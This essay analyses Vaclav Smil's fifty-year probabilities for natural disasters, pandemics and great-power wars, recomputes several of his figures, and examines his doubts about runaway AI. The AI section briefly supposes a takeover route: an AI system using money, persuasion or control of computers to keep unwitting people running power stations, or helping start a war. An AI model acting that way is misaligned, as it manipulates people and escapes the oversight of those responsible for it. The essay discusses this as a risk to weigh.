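# Vaclav Smil's fifty-year catastrophe probabilities and his doubts about runaway AI

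## What did Smil estimate, and how did he get his figures?

In his 2008 book *Global Catastrophes and Trends: The Next Fifty Years*, the Canadian scientist Vaclav Smil estimated the chances of sudden events that could change world history by about 2058. He gave percentages for asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and wars. He got these figures by counting how often such events had already happened, which is also why he gave none for a takeover by machines. He had treated that idea in an earlier article as close to science fiction.

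Smil is a Czech-born professor emeritus at the University of Manitoba and the author of more than forty books on subjects including energy, food and China's environment. Bill Gates wrote in 2013 that there was no author whose books he looked forward to more.

Smil (2005), in *The Next 50 Years*, published in *Population and Development Review*, estimated the likelihood of natural disasters, viral pandemics and large wars, and compared them with everyday risks. Smil (2008) expanded the article into a book, *Global catastrophes and trends*, which covers this material in one chapter and adds others on energy, the rise and decline of great powers, environmental change and the handling of risk. Both works use his term "fatal discontinuity" for a sudden event deadly enough to change the course of world history. According to The New York Review of Books, the book counts an event as a catastrophe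 if it unfolds within minutes to months, affects world history across at least a large region, and recurs at least once every million years. Ordinary earthquakes and floods don't qualify because their effects stay local. The only natural physical events that qualify are collisions with large objects from space, massive eruptions and the collapse of volcanoes into the sea.

### Why probabilities and not forecasts

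Smil distrusted prediction. He called his first chapter "How (not) to look ahead", and concluded from past attempts that "the only reliable forecast [is] our inability to forecast". He rejected both point forecasts, which name a value or a date, and scenarios, which tell a connected story about how the future might run. Neither method works well for fatal discontinuities. Forecasters usually extend a trend, which a discontinuity breaks. Scenario writers have to imagine the particular cause, and in the past nobody could have imagined it in many cases. In *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History*, an excerpt from the book, Smil gives the example of 1790, when no Prussian officer or tsarist general could have suspected that a Corsican named Napoleon Bonaparte would redraw the map of Germany and then march on Moscow.

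Estimating the probability of a whole class of events requires much less knowledge than predicting a particular one. Nobody in 1790 could have predicted Napoleon, but anyone with a list of earlier wars could have calculated how often big ones occurred. Smil could therefore refuse to forecast and still aim to "identify major factors that will shape the global future", a phrase American Scientist (2009) quoted from the book, and evaluate their probabilities. The distinction between the two is small. Looking back in the first weeks of Covid-19, Smil (2020) wrote in *A Complete History of Pandemics* that he had not set out to make forecasts, and then that he had concluded another viral pandemic was certain.

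Smil wanted the numbers mainly to rank risks. He advised acting as "risk minimizers" and preferring "no-regrets" measures, which are worthwhile even if the risk estimate behind them is wrong. In *Predicting the future*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Martin Lewis reported that Smil wanted NASA to learn how to nudge asteroids off course and thought people had to live with the small chance of a mega-eruption. For such decisions, the difference between 15% and 20% hardly matters compared with the difference between one in ten and one in ten thousand.

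Smil therefore told readers to focus on "the proper order of magnitude" (the nearest factor of ten) of his estimate for a transformational war, rather than the particular figure. He used the term for a war that lastingly redistributes power across the world. He wrote that the chance might be 10% or 40%, but such a war would still be 10 to 100 times as likely as a globally destructive natural catastrophe.

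Smil was less consistent about how to respond to risks than about how to rank them. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books noticed that he called for preventive or preparatory action against a viral pandemic, but nine pages later wrote that there was no way to prepare for a highly virulent one that would kill more than 100 million people.

### Three classes of risk

In the 2005 article Smil sorted risks by the evidence behind them:

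- known risks with a historical record, which people can count;
- events that are possible but have never happened;
- events that are purely speculative, or that nobody has yet thought of.

He placed machine takeover among the speculative ones. (The article's abstract also speaks of "three classes" of event, but there the phrase means natural disasters, pandemics and transformational wars, all of which have a record.)

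The book arranges its chapter on fatal discontinuities by kind of event and does not visibly keep this scheme. The chapter covers natural catastrophes, influenza, and violent conflicts including terrorism, and ends with a part headed "Imaginable surprises". But the distinction still shows in what Smil was willing to calculate. Ferrara (2010), in a review also titled *Global Catastrophes and Trends*, noted that the book's threats include some that have never occurred, such as nuclear war. Smil worked through a probability for accidental nuclear war and then discarded it.

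The calculation starts from some twenty known American accidents and false alarms. If each carried a 1% chance of an accidental launch, the chance of getting through all twenty would be 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82%, close to the odds of surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Smil called this "at once correct reasoning and a meaningless calculation". He objected to the 1%. If officers first read a signal as an attack and discover a few minutes later that it was nothing, their estimate of the chance of avoiding war goes from zero to 100%, so no fixed probability describes the whole incident. For eruptions or impacts, an analyst can at least estimate the average interval by dividing a period of time by the number of events, but that method doesn't work for accidental nuclear war, which has never happened.

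Lewis, in Issues in Science and Technology, thought Smil paid too little attention to "unknown unknowns", world-changing events that nobody can yet imagine, and recommended the work of Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about rare and unprecedented shocks. This is a fair complaint about a limit of the method more than an oversight. Unprecedented events have no past frequency, so a total built from past frequencies leaves them out, and treating that total as the whole danger assumes that their probability is zero.

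### From a return interval to a probability

Where a record does exist, the arithmetic is short. Call the average time between events of one kind the return interval, R, and the period of interest the horizon, T, here 50 years. Assume that events strike independently of one another and at a steady average rate. Now cut the horizon into a large number of equal slices, n. Each slice has a chance of about T/(nR) of containing an event, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − T/(nR)) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get thinner, this product approaches exp(−T/R), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

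P = 1 − exp(−T/R)

When R is much longer than T, the result is almost exactly T/R. At a return interval of 500 years, for example, T/R gives 10% and the full formula gives 9.5%. But T/R overestimates the probability of frequent events. For something that happens every 50 years on average, it gives 100%, while the full formula gives 63%, because many fifty-year periods will contain no event and others will contain two or more.

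Smil's natural hazards are far rarer than that. For an asteroid at least one kilometre across, he took one impact per 400,000 years:

50 / 400,000 = 0.000125 = 0.0125%

That is one chance in 8,000, and the full formula changes it only from the fifth significant digit on. Smil also considers a landslide in the Canary Islands, in which the side of a volcano slides into the Atlantic and causes a giant tsunami. At a rate of one such collapse per 70,000 years, the fifty-year probability is 50 / 70,000, or about 0.07%.

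The same step in reverse converts a fifty-year probability into a return interval. Smil's 0.01% for an eruption on the scale of Toba, the Sumatran volcano that erupted about 74,000 years ago, implies one about every 500,000 years. The book's limit of one event per million years corresponds to 0.005%, the lowest fifty-year probability for any natural catastrophe that meets the limit.

| Event | Chance within 50 years | Rough odds | Source |
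|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid 1 km or more across | 0.0125% | 1 in 8,000 | Smil, 2005 article |
| Toba-scale eruption | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | Smil, 2005 article |
| Yellowstone eruption | 0.007% | 1 in 14,000 | Smil, 2005 article |
| Canary Islands landslide and tsunami | about 0.07% | 1 in 1,400 | Smil, 2005 article |
| Influenza pandemic | virtually 100% | near certain | Smil, book excerpt |
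| Transformational war | 15 to 20% | 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 | Smil, book excerpt |

The four natural-hazard figures come from the article, and the book may give different ones. Unlike the other rows, the influenza row covers a pandemic of any severity. Smil declined to say how likely a severe one was.

### How firm the natural-hazard figures are

Yellowstone shows that a precise-looking figure can rest on very little data. The volcano has had three enormous eruptions in the past 2.1 million years, which leaves only two gaps to average. *Global Catastrophes and Trends* (2009), an unsigned review in the journal *Disaster Prevention and Management*, quotes three readings that Smil offered in the book. There may be too few eruptions to conclude anything. The gaps may be shrinking, from about 800,000 years to 660,000, in which case a repeat of the last one would bring the next eruption in 20,000 years.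 Or the average gap of 730,000 years may be the best guide, which would leave about 90,000 years.

Dividing 50 by 730,000 gives 0.007%, the figure in the table. This formula gives the same chance whether the last eruption happened a century ago or a million years ago. The readings that end in 20,000 and 90,000 years instead assume that Yellowstone erupts on a rough timetable, which would make the chance for the next fifty years close to zero. The US Geological Survey favors the constant chance. In *Is Yellowstone overdue for an eruption?*, it calculates nearly the same average, about 725,000 years, and calls an average of two intervals "meaningless". That is a little too harsh if one only wants an order of magnitude. Given three eruptions in 2.1 million years, a standard 95% confidence range for the true return interval runs from roughly 240,000 to 3.4 million years. The fifty-year chance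 is then between about 0.0015% and 0.02%, a wide range but very small even at the top.

Asteroids raise a similar difficulty. According to the *Disaster Prevention and Management* review, Smil noted that estimates of how many objects might hit the Earth differ by as much as a factor of ten. An error in the return interval changes the probability by the same factor, so if impacts were ten times as frequent as he assumed, the probability would be 0.125% instead of 0.0125%.

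The ranking of the four natural hazards is not very reliable. The estimate for the most likely, the Canary Islands landslide, is only ten times the estimate for the least likely, a Yellowstone eruption, and the estimates could be off by about that much. The figures do support the conclusion that each of these events is very unlikely within fifty years.

Smil also made this point using the risk of death per hour. In affluent countries about one person in a million dies every hour. Driving raises a person's risk by half for as long as the drive lasts, smoking nearly doubles it, and terrorism adds about a thirtieth of what driving adds. On the same scale, a 0.0125% chance of a one-kilometre asteroid strike over fifty years would raise the hourly risk of death by about one part in 3,500, even if the strike killed everyone on Earth, which is far more than anyone expects of an object that size.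 The comparison is sensible for a person deciding what to worry about, but it ignores whether the deaths come one at a time or all at once, which matters a good deal to world history.

The gap between the natural hazards and war is a more reliable result, and on the article's figures it is wider than the 10 to 100 times that Smil claimed. The 20% chance of war is about 280 times the chance of the Canary Islands landslide and 1,600 times that of the asteroid. The four natural hazards' chances add up to only about 0.1%, so war is roughly 200 times as likely as even one of them occurring. Either the book's natural-hazard figures are higher than the article's, or Smil was being cautious. No plausible error in the asteroid or volcano estimates would close the gap, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the war figure, which Smil drew from just five wars.

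## Do the war and pandemic figures hold up?

Smil's five transformational wars are the Napoleonic Wars, the Taiping rebellion in China, the American Civil War and the two World Wars. Smil admitted that historians have no agreed list and called his own "fairly restrictive". He included the Taiping rebellion because it fatally weakened the Qing dynasty and killed about 20 million people, and the American Civil War because it opened the way to American economic primacy. He left out the wars and massacres in Congo, Cambodia and Sudan, each of which killed more than a million people but hardly affected the rest of the world.

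### The 20% chance of war

| War | Began | Ended | Years since the previous start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 1796 | 1815 | |
| Taiping rebellion | 1851 | 1864 | 55 |
| American Civil War | 1861 | 1865 | 10 |
| World War I | 1914 | 1918 | 53 |
| World War II | 1939 | 1945 | 25 |

The four gaps average just under 36 years. Smil gave the mean as about 35 years and wrote that it implied a chance of roughly 20% for a new transformational war in the next 50 years. It implies a much higher one. Putting 35 years into the constant-rate formula gives

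P = 1 − exp(−50/35) = 0.76

or 76%. A 20% chance would need one such war every 224 years, and Smil's lower figure of 15% would need one every 308.

Smil did not show his calculation, but he may have counted years of war instead of wars. He added up the lengths of the five conflicts to get 42 years of fighting in two centuries, and 42/200 is 21%. (His dates add up to 46 years, or 43 if the overlap in the 1860s counts once, but the share hardly changes.) That percentage is the chance that a year picked at random from those two centuries fell during a transformational war. It does not directly measure the chance that a new one will begin within fifty years.

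Correcting the mistake doesn't change Smil's ranking, since a higher figure only puts war further ahead of asteroids and volcanoes. But it raises the chance of war from one in five to three in four, which is above the 10 to 40% range he allowed for.

### The case for a lower number

There are good reasons to think 76% is too high. Averaging the gaps between wars leaves out the years since 1945, because no later war has ended that gap. Spreading the five wars over the 212 years from 1796 to the book's publication gives one every 42 years. Smil noted that including the eighteenth century would reduce his numbers further. He excluded it because most major powers of that time, such as Qing China and Mughal India, were near the end of their influence.

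The wars may also cluster. World War II grew partly out of the settlement of World War I, so treating the two as independent exaggerates how often the world falls into such a conflict. The Taiping rebellion and the American Civil War overlapped, though neither caused the other. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in conflicts between pairs of states from 1816 to 2014. The time from the end of one conflict to the start of the next between the same two states followed a power law, which produces more very short and very long gaps than a constant rate does. But that result applies to pairs of states, while Smil's figure covers the whole world.

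| Way of counting | One war every | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between starts | 35 years | 76% |
| Five wars, 1796 to 2008 | 42 years | 69% |
| Five wars, 1700 to 2008 | 62 years | 56% |
| Three clusters, 1796 to 2008 | 71 years | 51% |
| Smil's estimate | 224 years | 20% |

None of these adjustments brings the estimate close to 20%. The small sample doesn't explain the difference either, because five wars in 212 years give a standard 95% confidence range of 32% to 94% for the fifty-year chance.

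A figure of 20% depends on arguing that the world changed after 1945, and nuclear deterrence is the obvious reason. Leaders who expect a great-power war to destroy their own cities have a strong motive to avoid it. At one transformational war every 35 years, the chance of none beginning between 1945 and 2008 was about 17%. At one every 224 years, it was 75%. The absence of such a war therefore favors the lower rate by more than four to one. But if deterrence changed the rate completely, the five earlier wars can't be used to estimate the present rate, and 63 years without such a war are compatible with a fifty-year chance anywhere from almost nothing to about 90%. The 20% would then be a judgement rather than an estimate derived from the record.

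Smil did not make this argument. He listed other reasons for optimism, including the European Union, the end of Cold War hostility between America and Russia, and Japan's constitution, but warned against relying on them over long spans of history. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made that warning look sensible.

### Have large wars become rarer?

Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tested whether chance could explain the quiet since World War II, using records of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Their starting dates fit a constant rate, with a new war every 1.91 years on average. The sizes of the larger wars fit a power law, in which a few wars are vastly bigger than the typical one. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had proposed both patterns in the mid-twentieth century. Smil relied on Richardson's conclusion that wars are largely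 random, which implies using a constant-rate formula.

Clauset called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether chance could produce such a slowdown, he kept the historical starting dates and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the record. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The peace would have to last about another century before statisticians could distinguish it from luck. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset estimated the wait at 100 to 140 years and said that a model that included details such as who fought and why might shorten it.

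The test is weak because there have been so few large wars, so it doesn't prove that nothing changed. Clauset concluded only that any change cannot have been dramatic. For Smil's 20% to be right, the rate of transformational wars would have to have fallen to less than a sixth of what it was, from one every 35 years to one every 224. If it fell only by about half, as the rate of Clauset's large wars did, the fifty-year chance would be 51%.

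Clauset also estimated a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as World War II, about 16.6 million. That is roughly 25% per fifty years, close to Smil's figure, but it covers only wars at least as deadly as the worst on Smil's list, and most of the others were far smaller. Clauset's fitted curve implies a higher chance for smaller wars. In 181 years, 51 wars caused at least 7,061 battle deaths, and the curve implies that about 7% of such wars reach a million. At that rate, a war with at least a million battle deaths occurs about every 49 years, and the chance of one within fifty years is 64%. The comparison with Smil is rough, because Clauset's data exclude civil wars and because a war can kill a million soldiers without being transformative.

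Researchers who see a decline in war often adjust for population growth. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) examined war sizes from 1816 to 2007 and found that wars did not become more severe even though the population grew strongly, which suggests a falling risk for the average person. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. His objection is strongest for a question like Smil's, which is about how often such wars begin rather than the share of humanity they kill.

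In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025), Clauset, Walter and colleagues still described claims of a lasting postwar decline in war as controversial. They found that large wars mostly become large through escalation, and only rarely because they start with intense fighting or last unusually long. A transformational war could therefore begin as an ordinary one. Each further year of war carries about a 10% risk that the annual number of deaths will double, and a 1% risk that it will rise tenfold or more. Very large civil wars tend to subside, but wars between states remain as likely to grow as to shrink.

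### Has there been a transformational war since 2008?

The war in Ukraine is the strongest candidate. *Crisis-induced differences in attention towards Ukraine in Twitter 2008-2023* (2026) cites estimates of close to 2 million casualties, a term that normally includes the wounded. It also mentions disrupted grain exports to Africa, swings in the oil price and geopolitical shifts. More exact death counts would be hard to get. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The underreported death toll of wars* that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a standard source, most likely undercounts war deaths by an unknown amount.

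But Smil's main criterion is a lasting redistribution of power across the world, and it is too early to say whether Ukraine meets it. He saw the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, as attempts to maintain or challenge the outcome of World War II, and one could see Ukraine the same way. The effects can also take a long time to appear. China's imperial order fell in 1912, nearly fifty years after the Taiping rebellion ended. By that standard, it might not be possible to judge a war that began in 2022 until after Smil's fifty years are over.

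If no war since 2008 qualifies, the world has gone eighteen years without one. The chance of that was 92% if Smil's 20% is right and 60% if 76% is right. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely should now favor Smil's by about three to two, which is very weak evidence. Even a full fifty years without such a war, until 2058, would have a 24% chance under the higher figure.

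### Influenza

Smil counted six influenza pandemics in the previous two centuries, beginning in 1830, 1836, 1889, 1918, 1957 and 1968. The gaps between them were 6, 53, 29, 39 and 11 years, an average of about 28. He added the average gap to 1968 to get 1996, and the longest gap to 1968 to get 2021, and wrote that the world was well inside a "high-risk zone" between those years. He concluded that another influenza pandemic within 50 years was virtually certain.

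With an average gap of 28 years between pandemics, the constant-rate formula gives a probability of 1 − exp(−50/28), or about 83%, for at least one in fifty years. Smil reached nearly 100% by treating the longest gap on record, 53 years, as a limit, which meant the next pandemic had to arrive by 2021. The same reasoning makes Yellowstone seem overdue for an eruption. At a constant rate, about 15% of gaps would be longer than 53 years, so five recorded gaps are too few to establish a limit.

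Smil had better support from virology. H5N1 bird flu had become established in Asian poultry, and between December 2003 and October 2007 it killed 201 of the 329 people with confirmed infections. The virus did not spread easily to humans, and Smil accepted that a different strain might cause the next pandemic. This evidence justifies an estimate somewhat above 83%, though it doesn't provide a specific figure.

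Smil called any estimate of the next pandemic's severity largely speculation. Only one of the six pandemics, in 1918–19, was severe. A rate of one severe pandemic in two centuries implies about a 22% chance of another within fifty years.

Yet the book also seems to contain an estimate for severe pandemics. In a review published by the American Physical Society, the Pittsburgh professor Bernard L. Cohen reported that the book gave a 1% chance of 40 million influenza deaths within 50 years, and the same chance of 40 million deaths from a very large war. A 1% chance in 50 years implies one such pandemic every 5,000 years. But the pandemic of 1918–19 killed about 50 million people, by the estimate Smil considered best, when the world had less than a third of today's population. Unless Cohen misread the book, Smil's figure for the worst pandemics was much too low.

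### The 2009 pandemic and Covid-19

The World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009, about a year after the book came out. The virus was an H1N1 strain, not the H5N1 that Smil had worried about. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. Scientific American's *Deadly Pandemic* noted that it was milder than people had first feared. It killed far fewer than the 7 million that Smil had cited as an optimistic forecast. Another influenza pandemic did come, however, which was also likely on the 83% estimate.

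Covid-19 was far deadlier, but it does not count toward the influenza figure because a coronavirus causes it. The World Health Organization estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would be expected in normal years. The pandemic confirmed Smil's broader warnings that the world remained highly vulnerable to a new viral pandemic and was not prepared for one.

Whether Covid-19 rivaled the worst pandemics on record depends on whether deaths are compared in total or as a share of population. Its death toll approaches the lowest estimates for the 1918–19 influenza pandemic, about 20 million. But Smil calculated that a pandemic killing the same share of today's larger population would cause at least 80 million deaths, more than five times the World Health Organization's figure for Covid-19.

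### Joel Cohen's review

The book's most prominent critic, Joel E. Cohen, a professor of populations at Rockefeller and Columbia universities, repeated the war figure of 15 to 20% without comment in his September 2009 review in The New York Review of Books. He noted the contradiction over whether anyone can prepare for a severe pandemic, and he also found factual errors about birth rates in Muslim countries. Smil had listed Malaysia among those with fertility near replacement level, although its rate was 2.9 children per woman, and had left out Turkey, at 2.2, and Tunisia, at 2.0. These errors weaken Smil's chapter on the great powers more than his probabilities.

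Cohen's complaint that Smil paid too little attention to hopeful trends is more relevant to the probabilities. Cohen said education, conservation, information technology and biotechnology could change history as much as any catastrophe. Estimating probabilities from counts of past events means assuming that such trends make no difference, yet better vaccines, for example, could make a severe pandemic less likely even if new viruses kept appearing at the same rate. Cohen also doubted that the exercise was worthwhile if it distracted people from present suffering, at a time when about one person in seven was chronically hungry.

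Smil seems not to have replied. The list of Cohen's articles at The New York Review of Books includes no exchange between them.

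## What did Smil say about runaway AI and the singularity, and do his reasons hold?

Smil discussed machine takeover in about two pages of his 2005 article, replying to three technologists. Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had warned in *Wired* in 2000 that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves beyond human control. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected robots to surpass human intelligence by about mid-century and eventually succeed humanity. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and computer scientist, expected machines to surpass human intelligence and people to merge with them.

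Smil considered all this close to science fiction. Killheffer's *Books*, in the magazine *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, reviewed Moravec's and Kurzweil's 1999 books together with a volume by Arthur C. Clarke. In a footnote, Smil also mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, which holds that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilization survives long enough to simulate its ancestors in detail, almost none that could do so does, or people now living are almost certainly inside such a simulation. Counting past events could not help to decide among them.

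In the article, Smil wrote less about the singularity than about robots. Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* a few months after the article came out. According to Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, his 1999 book did not yet describe a point beyond which people could no longer understand the course of events. Smil gave his views on that idea in later writing.

### Promised since the 1920s

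Smil pointed out that people had been promising intelligent robots since the 1920s and that none had arrived. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921 and in which robots wipe out nearly all of humanity. Eighty years of failed promises are a good reason to distrust new ones. Smil reasons the same way about nuclear fusion. In a webinar summarized in Fundación Bankinter's *Vaclav Smil*, he said he would bet nothing on fusion, which its supporters have said for decades is ten years away.

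But a run of failures is weaker evidence than it looks. If all we know is that an event hasn't happened in any of the past 80 years, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives a chance of 81/131, or 62%, that it won't happen in the next 50 either, and so a 38% chance that it will. Nobody should use 38% as a forecast, because the rule would give the same number for a perpetual-motion machine, which physics rules out. But the calculation does show that the broken promises alone don't justify a probability close to zero, and Smil had no reason comparable to the laws of physics for ruling out intelligent machines.

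Since then the promise has partly come true. No robot has the all-round competence of a plumber, but the language models of 2026 write software, prove new theorems and discuss almost any subject. The publisher's note to Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* repeats his old forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. That date may still be wrong, but it seems much more plausible now than it did in 2005.

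### Chess and general intelligence

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Smil objected that people don't play chess that way and that the victory showed no general advance in machine intelligence. He was right about Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

A program's method doesn't matter if the question is danger, because a program can find a flaw in a bank's software by means no human would use. Narrowness matters much more, but Smil's evidence came from a single design that researchers have since changed, and the field has largely moved away from narrow systems. Developers now train one model on an enormous body of text and then on many kinds of task, and the same model can translate a contract, debug a program and answer a medical question.

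Smil later updated the argument in *Invention and Innovation* (2023). Computers had by then beaten the best chess and Go players, so, he argued, AI ought to have taken over all medical diagnosis. Instead, IBM announced in January 2022 that it was selling Watson, its medical AI system, and leaving health care. He added that doctors had struggled even with electronic records. In a 2018 survey, 74% of respondents said the records had increased their workload.

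These cases are good evidence that a machine can excel at a contest and still disappoint in a hospital. They are much weaker evidence about what AI will eventually be able to do. Watson predates current models, and one product's commercial failure, like Deep Blue's victory, is a poor guide to how later systems will perform.

### Who would build and power the machines?

Smil also argued that machines could not design themselves and would need people to supply them with materials and energy. This is his best argument, but only the claim about physical supply has held up, not the one about software.

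AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, including some of the code used to build the next models. It therefore does a good deal of the work of designing its successors, but people still set the goals, check much of the work and decide which models to train.

Every AI model runs on chips that people manufacture, in buildings that people construct and cool. According to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*, data centers use around 1.5% of the world's electricity. In his webinar, Smil discussed forecasts that AI will need about 50 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States by 2030 and about 100 worldwide. A city of a million people in a rich country uses roughly one gigawatt continuously. Some technology companies hope for small modular reactors, but supplying 50 gigawatts would take 1,000 of them at 50 megawatts each, and Smil noted that none yet operated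 commercially in the West.

Restarting old reactors is also slow. The Skeptic's *Leaving aside the wonder and the doom, we should appreciate the real-world* describes the planned restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner shut down in 2019 because it was unprofitable. The refurbishment costs $1.6 billion and depends on a twenty-year contract to supply Microsoft's data centers. The article calls AI "heavy industry", which is how Smil sees it.

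But a takeover might not need an independent supply, since rulers have always relied on other people's labor. Napoleon, Smil's example of an unforeseeable shock, got his muskets and bread by paying, commanding or frightening the people who provided them. An AI system with money, persuasive skill or control of important computers might similarly keep people working at power stations, and many of them might not know whom they were working for.

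A fatal discontinuity, in Smil's sense, doesn't require permanent rule by machines. If an AI system helped start a great war and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power grid, the event would still qualify.

Dependence does give people some protection, because whoever controls the electricity can cut it off if they notice the trouble in time and can manage without the systems they are switching off. It also slows the machines' expansion, since copying software takes minutes but building a power station takes years. Smil's argument is therefore strong against Moravec's picture of robots replacing humanity, but weak against the possibility that people lose control of machines while continuing to supply them.

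Smil made a related ecological argument against microbes that would devour everything. The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes his warning that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Drexler put "bacteria" in quotation marks because he meant artificial machines that copy themselves, a danger usually known as "gray goo". The ecological limits on living microbes don't automatically apply to such machines, but the machines would still need energy and raw materials, so Smil was right to ask where these would come from.

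### A chance of 75% or 0.75%

Smil held that nobody could say whether the chance of a machine takeover was 75% or 0.75%. The two figures differ by a factor of 100, so he could not meet even his modest aim of getting the order of magnitude right. His view was a fair description of the state of knowledge in 2005, and the estimates other researchers have published since still vary widely.

Even the lower figure, 0.75%, is 60 times the 0.0125% that Smil gave for the impact of a one-kilometer asteroid, and more than seven times the combined chance of all four natural hazards he calculated. If the true chance lay anywhere between his two numbers, machine takeover would be more likely than any of those hazards. Smil presumably chose the numbers for effect, and the true chance could be far below 0.75%. But if nobody can tell whether the chance is large or small, we shouldn't treat it as small, and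 Smil came close to doing that when he placed the idea near science fiction.

Smil handled accidental nuclear war differently. In the book he dismissed the Russian-roulette calculation, writing that the size of the risk depends entirely on the assumptions behind it, but he still took the risk seriously. Dick Pountain, reviewing *Global Catastrophes and Trends* for *Political Quarterly* in 2008, reported that Smil considered nuclear war, accidental or deliberate, and a virulent influenza pandemic the least unlikely of the great catastrophes. The reviewer in *American Scientist* also understood nuclear war and influenza to be his two most likely cataclysms.

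Smil could rank the risk of accidental nuclear war without a percentage because he knew a lot about how one might begin. He cited hundreds of false alarms during the Cold War, caused by faults in communication links, errors in computerized control systems and misread signals. He could also tell which way the risk was moving. It rose in a crisis, when officers were more likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack. It probably also rose as more countries acquired nuclear weapons, about one every five years since 1945. The end of the Soviet Union had mixed effects on the risk, because Russia had far fewer warheads but its equipment was aging and its command structure was weaker. Smil also cited an estimate of the possible harm, which was that missiles from a single Russian submarine could kill about 6.8 million people in eight American cities almost at once.

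The different treatment was defensible in 2005. Nuclear weapons existed and had nearly gone off by mistake, whereas nobody had built a machine capable of taking over anything. That defense is weaker now that capable AI systems exist and developers can test them, record their failures and study what makes those failures more common. This evidence allows the kind of judgement Smil was willing to make about nuclear war, based on known mechanisms and warning signs. It doesn't produce a reliable probability of takeover, just as the false alarms didn't produce one for nuclear war.

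Smil's dislike of expert quarrels may also have contributed to his doubts about runaway AI. Joel Cohen reported in The New York Review of Books that Smil was contemptuous of "irreconcilable expert appraisals", in which specialists without reliable information hold directly opposite views. AI risk is one such dispute. But Smil was also annoyed by climate forecasting and described some of its predictions as "elaborate speculations", yet he still listed global warming among the dangers that called for preventive action.

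### Could people only watch?

Smil's last reason was that if a takeover by machines was inevitable, people could only watch it happen. This doesn't answer Joy, who thought the danger was avoidable and proposed in his essay that scientists give up the most dangerous lines of research. The remark applies better to Moravec and Kurzweil, who wrote more as if the outcome were settled.

The larger problem is that Smil did not reason this way about influenza. He called another pandemic virtually certain, yet Pountain reported that he thought vaccines and antiviral drugs worth paying for. Even when an event is inevitable, what people do beforehand can affect its timing and death toll. Smil could rightly answer that humanity recovers from pandemics and might never recover from a takeover, but that would give people more reason to delay a takeover and look for ways to make it less complete.

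Most people who worry about runaway AI think it depends on how companies build the systems and how governments control them, so they don't consider it inevitable. In this respect it is similar to nuclear war. Smil cited McGeorge Bundy, an American national security adviser during the Cold War, who thought the danger of accidental war had been small because the leaders on both sides were prudent and firmly in control. If prudence could reduce a risk that nobody could calculate in 1962, it might also reduce the risk from AI. Developers already test and monitor their models and restrict some uses, although their methods are imperfect.

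Smil's preference for "no-regrets" measures supports the same conclusion. Protecting power grids and hospitals from intruders is worthwhile whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI system, so it doesn't require choosing between 75% and 0.75% first.

### Smil's later statements on AI

Smil was skeptical about rapid technical change before the current wave of AI. The blog post *In praise of Vaclav Smil* describes him as dismissive of people who extend exponential curves into the future. In his history of modern technology, the great burst of invention came in the late nineteenth century, and much of what followed developed those inventions further.

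Smil applied this outlook to the singularity in *How the World Really Works* (2022). He told readers at the start that they would find neither laments about the world ending in 2030 nor infatuation with an AI that would soon transform everything. According to LSE's *Book review* (2022), the book covers the singularity among a broad range of risks, including viruses, diet and global warming. AIER counted the belief that all-encompassing AI was close among the delusions Smil attacked. Smil distinguished goods that people can't live without from things like a new social media profile or a more expensive smartphone. In a review for geologists, also titled *How the World Really Works*, Summerhayes took the book's lesson to be that AI was a distraction.

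A year later, *Invention and Innovation* gave AI only about two pages. TechSoc quotes Smil's conclusion that progress in AI "must be measured across decades and generations" and that most of intelligence was still well beyond programmed machines. The essay in American Affairs named Kurzweil and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as Smil's main targets. The book's timing was unlucky, since ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier and far more capable models followed within three years.

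In the same book, Smil wrote that nobody can judge at an early stage whether an invention will eventually be accepted or succeed commercially. He drew this rule from airships and supersonic airliners, which had looked promising and then disappeared. But it applies equally to inventions that look disappointing and then succeed, so it should have made him more cautious.

Smil was at his most dismissive in his 2024 essay *Innovation with grains of salt*. He mocked Kurzweil's predictions, including the claim that sometime between 2029 and 2035, aging would stop raising the yearly risk of death for people who looked after their health. He wrote that most media talk about AI was less extreme but still "supernaïve hype". When the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI would save the world, Smil replied with a list of what would save lives: eliminating nuclear weapons, developing Africa's economy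 and ending malnutrition. He did not expect language models to transform society, crime or politics, and wondered whether they would be good for much besides personalized rejection letters and cartoons in the style of Picasso.

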